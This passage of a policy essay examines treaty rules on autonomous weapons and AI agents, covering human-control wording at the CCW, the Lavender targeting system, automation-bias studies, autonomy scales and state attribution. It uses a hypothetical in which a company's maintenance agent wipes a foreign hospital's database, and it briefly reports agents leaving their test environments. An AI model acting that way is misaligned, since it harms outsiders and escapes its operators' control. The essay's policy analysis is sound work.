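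The order of the words mattered for the same reason. Israel argued that "human judgement and control", as a single phrase, encourages people to read it as meaning ongoing supervision. The chair changed this to "control and human judgment", which Greece and Britain could support. Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" in front of it might include a machine controlling itself.

The United States had gone further in March. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the American delegation proposed replacing human control with "good faith human judgement and care". Pakistan's delegate later explained that this would drop the requirement of capacity, because care is a standard for how a person behaves and capacity is the ability to do something. A commander who studied the road diligently and then launched a drone that nobody could recall would have shown care without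 the capacity to act on new information. By September the American position was more mixed. The delegate called three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. The delegate also thought it too weak to say that people "can" limit a weapon's effects. But the United States wanted the ability to cancel an attack only "to the extent feasible", and opposed requiring deactivation "in a timely manner".

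Türkiye's view that the elements create no new obligations extends to human control. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate says that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate adds that the rule on mission parameters allows autonomous functions that a person has authorised beforehand, such as navigation and self-protection. Delegations agreed that constant control is not required. But if the text creates no new standard, a state that believes IHL requires nothing after launch can endorse every paragraph without changing its practice.

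### What states removed, and what the ICRC wanted to add

According to Human Rights Watch, references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also removed before the adoption. Removing design and development shifts attention towards the moment of use, although engineers settle much of a weapon's behaviour years earlier. The December draft had called only for due regard to ethical considerations in the chain of command. These considerations matter when a strike is legal but still troubling. For example, IHL generally permits an attack on retreating soldiers, but an officer might hold fire where a machine would not. The United Arab Emirates was flexible about mentioning ethics, but wanted a clear line between ethical considerations and legal duties.

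The four technical terms came from the July draft. A system is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it does so consistently. It is explainable if people can understand why it produced a result. Britain's delegate defined a traceable system as one whose data and decision steps an investigator can reconstruct. The ICRC thought these requirements complemented the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the September session, urged states to keep them.

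Some delegations objected that the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability have no settled meaning in IHL. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, two academic delegations, from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, argued that other parts of the text already covered most of the substance. They said that a weapon is predictable if its users can anticipate its effects, that the paragraphs on testing and biased data deal with reliability, and that the requirement that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits deals with explainability. They thought deleting the terms did limited damage to these three but more to traceability, which the text covered least, so they proposed that states keep records such as operational logs.

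Segye Ilbo's *AI 무기 전장 확산 속 국제 규범 '난항'…11월 후속 논의*, a Korean account of a Washington Post report from 26 September, says that states also deleted from the elements a provision for people to review AI-selected military targets before attacking them. The Post noted that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains requirements similar to those that states deleted.

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. It would prohibit a drone that looks for human figures carrying rifles, but an anti-tank drone would remain lawful because it looks for the tank, even though the tank has a crew.

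The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that selects human targets itself would pose no significant risk of violations. Its reasoning applies even to soldiers in a trench with no civilian for miles, who might seem to be lawful targets whoever or whatever selects them, because some of them will be wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals, a concern that would remain even if the machines became very good at recognising surrender.

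The ICRC's other addition would limit targets to objects that are military by nature. Earlier versions of the chair's text included this limit, and its removal is part of why the ICRC said the elements should do more than restate international humanitarian law.

### Approval by a person

None of these rules applies to targeting tools, or to the weapons that use their recommendations, if a person approves each target. Paragraph 25 does not specify how much thought the approval requires, so the treaty rules would treat an officer who approves a name after an hour with the intelligence file the same as one who approves it after a glance.

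Israel's Lavender system is the best-documented example. For *Lavender* (2024), an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described software that scored nearly everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that the army checked a sample, found the software right about 90% of the time, and then approved it for wide use. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

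If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly on it. The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts, a person checked the software's output before a strike, but the accounts differ on what that check involved. If the officers are right, it was a brief check of the target's sex, which did not establish whether he was a fighter. IHL already required attackers to do everything feasible to verify that, so the failure would breach the existing rule on precautions. The extra duties in the 2026 elements would not apply.

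Less is public about the war that the United States began against Iran in 2026. Segye Ilbo, citing the Post, reports that the US military used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report, says that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes whether the targets identified were the ones struck, or how long anyone spent on each, but the figures do show how fast reviewers would have had to work.

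Contracts with AI companies draw roughly the same line as the diplomats. Varella reports that Anthropic prohibits the use of its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and that the US government responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. A chatbot that suggests targets for officers to approve does not break that prohibition. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon reportedly bars its systems from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If IHL contains no such requirement, as several governments maintained in Geneva, the clause depends on regulation and Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon can change its own policy.

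### How people treat a machine's advice

A human approver protects civilians only if they sometimes reject the machine's recommendations for good reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information contradicts it. The December draft's instruction that states prevent and mitigate this bias "as much as possible" applied only to autonomous weapons, although the bias is at least as serious a problem with targeting tools.

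Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, used a simulated drone mission with more than 500 volunteers to test whether people trust a machine's advice about killing too much. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as friend or enemy, then had to decide whether to fire on one that reappeared without its mark. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer. Although the robot's opinions were random, participants reversed themselves in well over half of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The volunteers were not trained officers and nobody's life was at stake, so the exact figures may not carry over to a headquarters. But most officers approving strikes also have little information and little time.

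In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI might therefore move military staff from distrusting its advice to relying on it too much.

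Even a longer course may not be enough. Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors worked through six cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendation for each. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group given sound advice. The sample is small and the setting is medical, but these were professionals working in their own field, with more AI training than most targeting staff are likely to get.

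If a targeting tool like Lavender is right nine times in ten, an officer who always agrees with it is also right nine times in ten. An officer who overrules it on a hunch will probably do worse. Careful review therefore improves the result only if the reviewer has information that the software lacked.

### Making approval count

A **minimum review time** is the simplest rule to write. At 20 seconds per target, one officer can review 1,000 targets in under six hours. At ten minutes per target, the same list takes about 167 hours, or one twelve-hour shift for 14 officers. Staffing is a weak objection, since an army that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can assign 14 officers to review them. A stronger objection is that some targets move, and a fixed delay could let a missile launcher fire and escape. The rule could exempt urgent cases, but armies would then be tempted to call most cases urgent.

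There is some evidence that slowing people down reduces blind agreement with AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI adviser. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. These designs reduced blind agreement more than adding an explanation to the advice did, but participants liked them less. Waiting also doesn't guarantee careful review, since an officer can spend ten minutes looking at the same score.

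A rule requiring **independent evidence** would address that weakness. The reviewer would have to confirm the target from a source the software had not used, ideally before seeing its score. If the software flagged a man because of his phone contacts, checking his phone records again adds nothing, but a recent sighting of him at a weapons store would be new evidence. The evidence must also be relevant. The check that Abraham's sources described, which was whether the target was a man, may well have been independent of the software, but being a man is not evidence of being a fighter. This remedy is the most demanding and the most likely to catch a wrong name. It would also sharply reduce the number of targets, because many names have no second source. Armies would resist it for that reason, but without a second source they have little basis for thinking they have verified a target.

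A logging requirement would make the reviewer write down why the target is lawful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A log creates that accountability only if somebody reads it, and tired staff will soon paste in the same sentence each time.

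An officer's pattern of approvals is harder to fake than the reasons given for them. Suppose an officer approves 100 names in a row from software that is wrong one time in ten. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 names were correct is about 1 in 38,000. A commander who sees such a record can tell that the review is failing without reopening any cases.

A treaty could adopt these rules without widening paragraph 25, but it would need a separate provision for software that proposes or ranks targets. That provision would place the duty on the people who approve those targets. Parties to Additional Protocol I must already do everything feasible to verify a target, and the provision could build on this obligation by specifying what verification involves when software proposed the target.

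## When an AI agent counts as autonomous

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under paragraph 25 depends largely on who picked the target. The hospital example had no target, because nobody meant to touch the database that the company's agent wiped. It had no weapon either, because the same test program would have been normal in a check on the company's own machines.

The weapons definition is narrow mainly because it includes the words "target" and "force", and no equivalent words exist for software that books flights, edits files and moves money. If drafters dropped the military words and kept the structure, an agent would be autonomous if it selected an action and carried it out without further human intervention. That definition would be far too broad, because it would include a spam filter that selects and deletes messages without human approval.

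Autonomy is also harder to locate in software, because the same AI model can be a tool in one product and an agent in another. A model on its own only produces text. Engineers make it an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software called a harness. The model writes a command, the harness checks it against the permission rules, runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. In a chat window, the model can write the same command, but it doesn't run until a person copies it into another program.

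*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build this software, describes three common arrangements. The harness can wait for approval before every consequential action, let the agent act and then show somebody the results, or let it run until a risk appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step. Operators can choose a different arrangement for each task and tool. A missile crew makes a similar choice when it fires at one chosen tank or sends the missile to search a valley, but an agent may have dozens of such settings at once.

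Commercial products do not divide neatly into chatbots and agents either. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with Codex, which OpenAI sells as an agent for coding and other work. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns used an outside tool such as a browser or a file system, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. They acknowledge that tool use is an imperfect measure, but a treaty that exempted chatbots by name would also exempt many actions that chatbots take with tools.

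### Why "varying levels of autonomy" draws no line

The most widely used legal phrase for AI autonomy is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, put it in its definition of an AI system in 2019, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses it. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate this way and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions.

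The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require "some degree of independence" from human involvement, which excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. Even if a person types in every input, the system qualifies as long as it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. A chat assistant and an agent that runs unattended for a week both meet this test, so it does not distinguish between their degrees of autonomy.

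The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system is meant to separate AI from ordinary software, and the Act's heavier duties depend chiefly on what a system is for and how powerful its model is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission's help desk for the Act says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designation, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary. The Act has no category for agents as such. In April 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that it covers them "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*.

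In February 2026 the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a study of the vocabulary. Its summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes AI agents, which act with "a degree of autonomy", from agentic AI, in which several agents coordinate over long periods with minimal human supervision. A court would find "a degree" and "minimal" no easier to apply than "varying levels".

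### Scales of autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of agents from computer science and identified four properties, each with a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Its scale follows the one engineers use for self-driving cars and runs from a system that can act only as a person dictates (A.0) to one that performs every task without oversight (A.5). Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings. Goal complexity ranges from systems with a single direct aim to systems that generate their own goals, and generality ranges from one task to everything that people do with their minds.

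Together the four scores form a profile. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets A.3 for autonomy, and so does Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, when it can use tools. But AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy because it can change only the board, while Claude scores 3. A treaty clause based on autonomy alone would treat the two alike.

The efficacy score depends on how much an agent can change and on whether its environment is simulated, mediated (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. The hospital accident fits none of these classes well, since the server was real, the agent reached the database without going through a person, and it moved no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude mainly in the mediated class, with some capacity for direct action through software connections, and say that the scheme needs refinement. A treaty on agents would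 need a separate class for direct action on other people's computers, where most of the harm it covers would happen.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy more narrowly, as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without its user. They separate it from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. Their five levels take their names from the user's role. Applied to the agent that checks a company's network, they would look roughly like this:

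| Level | The user's role | How the network check would run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee decides what to inspect, and the agent suggests commands on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They write a plan together and divide the work, and the employee can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work and asks for advice, and the employee can pause it but may be unable to take over |
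| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only if something blocks it or a step needs a signature |
| 5 | Observer | The employee can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

The model, the tools and the request can be identical at all five levels, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision. At level 4 the agent asks for help when it meets a login screen, but the connection to the hospital was open, so the agent would have had no reason to ask. The employee would have heard about the hospital only if the company had listed "leaving our network" as a step that needs approval.

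Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. The developer would submit the agent with evidence about its behaviour, and the body would test it. One proposed test starts with no human help and adds a little more in each round until the agent succeeds. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, because either can change how the agent behaves. This could work for a company that sells one fixed product, but it would work badly for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users switch between permission modes with a keyboard shortcut.

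A treaty that adopted this scale would have to change its definition of the user. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, so an agent that waits for a second agent's instructions can be at level 1 even if no person has looked at either of them for days. Pakistan's delegate had the same worry in Geneva when "control" appeared without "human" in front of it. The treaty would also have to define the level numbers, because existing scales use them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes an earlier one by Morris and colleagues in which level 3 describes the AI as a collaborator, whereas level 3 in the newer scale describes the user as a consultant.

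### How often people let agents run

How people set these permissions affects which products a treaty would cover. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions. Claude Code then required approval for each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure was above 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median run lasted about 45 seconds.

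Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people had switched from approving steps to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, so it can prevent further deletions but will often be too late to stop the first.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These figures come from one company and are rough, because a model classified the actions and Anthropic could not see what its customers' staff checked afterwards.

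Newer data show how well users review an agent's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. The 97% alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. In a more informative experiment, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

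Anthropic then made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans, and in October announced the same change for most of its other apps. Anthropic sells the product and gains if people interrupt it less. The testers were also not working on their own code and had little to lose, so a developer with a real database at stake might look harder. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant requests wear people down, but pointed out that the automated check still misses 11% and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

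A treaty that counted only human approval would classify Claude Code's new default as autonomous and the old one as supervised, although the old one let through far more dangerous commands in the experiment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) states that if people approve as a formality, an agent is more autonomous than its settings indicate. It suggests measuring how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted errors. Inspectors could ask for the same records, and similar ones would expose an officer who approves every name on a target list.

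### The argument over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that very capable AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but does not drive the car. This would avoid the question of when an AI agent counts as autonomous, because a person would decide what to do with each answer and could reject a bad one before acting on it.

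The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would lose to agents. An agent is worth more to a buyer because nobody has to carry out its answers by hand. It also becomes better at its task, since a system that chooses what to look up, which experiment to run and where to use computing power learns more than one that waits for instructions. Developers therefore have commercial and technical reasons to turn a tool into an agent.

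The usage data support the commercial half. Johnston and colleagues found that weekly users of Codex grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

In 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, revived Karnofsky's idea in the essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre would stop developers from building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He does not object to autonomy alone, as in a self-driving car, which can do only one thing. He would enforce the ban mainly with caps on computing power, which inspectors could check more easily than permission settings. But a cap limits only the size of the model, so a company could still give any model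 below it a harness and let it run on its own.

### Four scope clauses

A treaty could define the agents it covers in at least four ways. A **capability** clause covers any system whose model exceeds a set amount of training computation or passes a specified skill test. A **permission** clause covers any system that may act on other systems without a person approving each action. A **severity** clause covers any system that could cause serious harm, whoever approves its actions. The fourth option, **no threshold**, applies the duty to all software. These options classify four familiar systems quite differently.

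| Clause | Chat assistant | Coding agent that asks before each step | Same agent, approval switched off | A state's offensive cyber agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | In, if its model is powerful enough | Same answer | Same answer | In only if its model is powerful enough |
| Permission | Mostly out | Out | In | In, unless officers approve each step |
| Severity | Usually out | Depends on what it can reach | Depends on what it can reach | In |
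| No threshold | In | In | In | In |

The capability clause is the easiest to administer, and the EU's computing threshold is a working example. But it would treat the first three systems the same if they run on the same model. It could also miss the fourth, because a small model trained for break-ins might stay below the threshold. The NotPetya program, which used no AI model, spread by itself in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide.

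The permission clause is the one closest to paragraph 25. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) offers a version for states. It defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that, within limits a state has authorised, picks its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions without real-time approval of each engagement. The paper applies this definition to two attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid. The 2016 attack, which blacked out part of Kyiv for an hour, meets the definition because the software chose its actions. The 2015 attack does not, because human operators directed it. The difference is irrelevant to a hospital that loses power. A state could also escape the clause by having an officer click "approve" for each of the agent's actions, though the experiment with the paid testers suggests that such approval would be worth little.

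A severity clause applies whether a human or the agent triggered the action. EU law already takes this approach for high-risk systems, such as safety components of products. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not take a system out of that class, because it does not change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. Drafters could adapt the scale in Anthropic's August article, which gives 0 to a mistake that a user can fully undo, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 to irreversible harm to a whole company.

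Severity is hard to use as a test because somebody has to predict it. The agent in the hospital example was meant to do routine maintenance, and nobody would have listed a hospital among the things it could damage. In 2026 some agents that were expected to have no effect on outsiders left the environments in which companies were testing them. The clause should therefore depend on what an agent can reach with the access and skills it has. It would then cover many agents that have an internet connection and can run code, which is broad but probably right.

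### The duty decides how much the definition matters

If the treaty bans the systems it covers, every company needs to know in advance whether its product is legal, and mistakes in the clause have serious consequences. A capability clause would outlaw chat assistants. A permission clause would outlaw the ordinary way many people now write software, and a company could comply by restoring a request that users approve 97% of the time. A severity clause alone would cover too much, since much useful software "could cause serious harm". The narrowest workable ban would combine severity with permission and name the prohibited acts, such as an agent disabling a hospital or a power grid in another country without a specific human decision. The ICRC takes a similar approach to weapons, restricting certain targets without trying to settle what autonomy is.

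The definition of autonomy matters less under a duty of care, which requires reasonable steps, because what is reasonable already varies with the danger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a system with restricted autonomy may need only periodic review, whereas a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. If a treaty covered a harmless agent, its developer would have to do very little. The treaty could therefore define autonomy broadly or not at all, and disputes would be about what a careful government or company should have done. The main drawback is that small developers cannot easily tell how much care will satisfy a foreign court.

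The definition of autonomy hardly matters for attribution. Nayak and colleagues point out that an army's acts are attributed to its state whether a person or a machine performed them, so a state answers for its army's cyber agent however autonomous the agent is. The UN's model law on automated contracts likewise links a system's acts to a person without grading the system's autonomy. If the hospital's government cannot attribute the wiping of the database to another state, the reason is that a private company ran the agent, and switching the agent's approval requests back on would not change that.

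Writing a threshold into an attribution rule can do harm. Nayak and colleagues propose a model clause that makes a state responsible for its autonomous cyber systems unless the state shows that the system scored well enough on their measure of human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Existing law has no such exception for a soldier who exceeds orders, so their clause could let a state escape responsibility that it would otherwise bear.

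### One treaty or two

A single definition can cover both weapons and AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI agent" as any system, in software or hardware, that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one, and it expressly includes autonomous weapons. Under a single treaty based on this definition, states would not have to decide whether an armed drone that runs on a commercial model falls under the weapons rules or the software rules.

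The definition would also exclude some weapons because it requires AI. The Harpy, for example, might not qualify because it only compares radar signals with a stored library. Widening the definition to all software would include the spam filter again.

The larger objections concern the duties and who would owe them. The weapons rules build on IHL and bind armed forces, which can refuse to launch until a commander has assessed the attack. Rules for agents would mostly affect companies in peacetime, through the governments that supervise them. A duty to limit an attack's area and duration would be irrelevant to a firm that uses an agent for its accounts. The negotiations are also years apart. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written for Just Security by policy specialists at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, concentrates on cross-border harm and human rights and leaves military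 risks aside. It argues that governments should first apply the general rules they already have, such as respect for other states' sovereignty. It also reports that more than 300 experts and 90 organisations had called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. With weeks to go, governments have not concluded one. A state that wanted to delay limits on weapons would have reason to insist that the two subjects be negotiated together.

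Two treaties with the same rule on attribution are therefore the better course. They would need to be drafted carefully so that a state's offensive cyber agents do not fall outside both. Paragraph 25 covers weapons that engage targets with force, and it is unclear whether deleting data counts as force. Nayak and colleagues note that the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, the main scholarly guide to the law on cyber operations, disagreed over whether disabling a system without physical damage is an attack. A treaty on agents might copy the EU's AI Act and exempt military systems. Neither treaty might then cover an agent that an army sends to wipe a foreign hospital's records. To prevent this, the agent treaty should apply to armed forces and intelligence services whenever their agents can reach civilian systems abroad, and should state that IHL continues to apply in war.

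## Attribution: when a machine's act is a state's act

One attribution rule could cover both autonomous weapons and AI agents, because the existing rules depend on the relationship between a state and whoever acted for it, not on the technology. The standard text is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), which mentions organs, persons, groups and entities but no machines. To apply it to the circling drone, a lawyer has to find the human conduct behind the strike, such as the launch, and decide whether that conduct was the state's. Proving who launched the drone is a separate problem, so the cases below assume the facts are known.

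### From a person to the state

Conduct becomes a state's act in four main ways:

- **Organs (Article 4).** The conduct of anyone who belongs to the state's machinery is the state's conduct. This covers a private soldier or a village policeman as much as a minister.
- **Public authority (Article 5).** Some private bodies use powers that normally belong to government because a law has given them those powers. One of the commission's examples is a private security firm whose staff guard prisoners. While they use those powers, they act for the state.
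- **Instructions, direction or control (Article 8).** A private person or group acts for the state when it carries out the conduct on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- **Adoption (Article 11).** A state can make private conduct its own afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it. In November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, did not treat the initial seizure as Iran's act. It did treat the continued occupation as Iran's act, because Ayatollah Khomeini had endorsed it and the authorities chose to prolong it.

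Under Article 7, whatever an organ or an empowered body does in its official capacity is the state's act, even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys orders. In the Caire case of 1929, Mexico was held responsible for two officers who shot a French citizen after he refused to give them money, because they had used their position as officers to do it.

If none of these rules applies, the conduct is private. The state may still have failed in its own duty to prevent the harm.

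### How much control is enough

Most disputes arise under Article 8, because it does not define control. The ICJ set a strict test in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The United States had backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted it held responsible for their abuses. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) lists the kinds of support that the court found insufficient: financing, organising and equipping the group, selecting its targets, and planning an operation as a whole. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed the abuses. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, including mining Nicaraguan harbours and arming the rebels.

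The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia loosened the test in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. The judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, because that affected which crimes applied. They held that a state's "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough to attribute the group's acts to the state. The state had to help plan or coordinate the group's military activity, not just pay and equip it, but it did not have to order particular acts. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required specific instructions or later public approval.

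In 2007 the ICJ returned to the question in its judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It accepted that overall control might help to determine whether a war is international, but rejected it as a test for attributing conduct to a state because it stretched the connection between the state and the conduct too far. Bosnia had not proved that Serbia instructed or effectively controlled the Bosnian Serb forces in the massacre at Srebrenica. The court therefore did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had breached its separate duties to prevent and punish it.

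The ICJ's test is the leading test for state responsibility, and Nayak and colleagues note that the commission's commentary also follows it. The choice between the two tests matters most when a state arms and advises a group without directing its battles. A government that wanted to keep its distance from autonomous weapons would probably supply them to a group under the same arrangement.

### Five cases

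| Case | Article that decides it | Is the harmful act the state's? | What autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An army's drone mistakes a bus for a tank | 4 | Yes | Almost nothing |
| A contractor operates the drone for the army | 5 or 8 | Usually | A little, because software staff can influence many attacks |
| A state gives autonomous weapons to a proxy force | 8 | Only if it controls the operation | A lot, because the supplier's settings can limit each attack |
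| A company's agent wipes a foreign hospital's database | 8 or 11, if either applies | Normally not | A lot, because a vague order can lead to a specific intrusion |
| Criminals hijack a state's agent | 4, but only for the state's own conduct | No | Some, because the state can more easily blame a hijacker |

**The army's drone** is the simplest case. The soldiers who launched it are organs of the state, and no article on state responsibility requires a person to have chosen the bus as the target. Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a war responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

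The drone's mistake is harder to classify. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, relies on Article 7 in a discussion of AI in cyber operations and points out that states answer for organs that contravene their instructions. That rule fits a soldier who launches the drone over a forbidden road, but it fits the drone itself less well, because Article 7 is about organs, persons and entities, and a drone is none of these. It is simpler to treat the drone as equipment, so that the launch is the state's act and the deaths on the bus are a consequence of it. If the treaty described a weapon as "exceeding its authority", a state could argue that the weapon had stopped acting on its behalf.

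The contractor can come under either of two articles. If national law empowers the company's staff to use force on the state's behalf, Articles 5 and 7 apply, and the state is responsible even if a technician ignores the army's target list. Without such a law, the flights come under Article 8 because the army ordered them. Article 8 protects the victim less because Article 7 does not extend to it. The commission's commentary distinguishes unlawful acts that were incidental to the mission from those that clearly went beyond it. Hitting a bus while searching the assigned road for tanks would be incidental, but sending the drone to another valley to settle a private score would go beyond the mission.

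An engineer who takes orders only from an employer may, by writing an autonomous weapon's target profile, affect more attacks than any pilot does. The engineer's coding error does not become the state's conduct merely because the army bought the product. The army's decision to launch the weapon is still the state's conduct, and the error can affect whether that decision was unlawful.

The acts of a **proxy force** are harder to attribute. A government that gives a militia rifles has no say in where the militia aims them. A government that supplies loitering munitions may write the target library, restrict where the weapons can fly, install updates and keep the ability to disable every weapon remotely. It could cite Nicaragua to argue that this is only equipping a group and selecting its targets, which is not enough for attribution. It could also argue that Article 8 requires actual control,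 and that an unused ability to disable the weapons is weak evidence of it.

But a rebel commander could ignore a list of suggested targets, whereas a munition cannot attack anything outside its settings. If the supplier's officers load the target profile and set the search area for a particular raid, they decide where and against what the militia can use force. That looks like effective control of the operation. If they loaded a general library of profiles a year earlier and the militia chose every place and time, the supplier probably did not have effective control. The ICJ has never decided such a case. Under the Tadić test, the supplier would be responsible for much more of the militia's conduct if it regularly helped to plan or supervise the militia's campaign.

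The company's agent in the hospital case was acting only for the company, so none of the articles applies. The government's position would be different if a ministry had paid the company to find weak points in a neighbouring country's networks and left the details to the agent. In the Bosnia case, the ICJ looked for instructions about each operation in which violations occurred, not general instructions about the group's activities. A team of human hackers would probably have discussed the hospital with somebody before breaking in, and that conversation could link the intrusion to the ministry. An agent given only a general order can break into the hospital's server without anyone having mentioned a hospital.

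Nayak and colleagues write that autonomy affects Article 8 no more than it affects Article 4. They are right about the wording. But it is hard to show that a state controlled a particular operation if no person did, and a government could set broad goals so that it could deny involvement. Article 11 might still help the hospital if officials learned of the open connection and took it over to read patients' files. It would not help if they merely praised the company, because the commentary distinguishes approving of conduct from adopting it.

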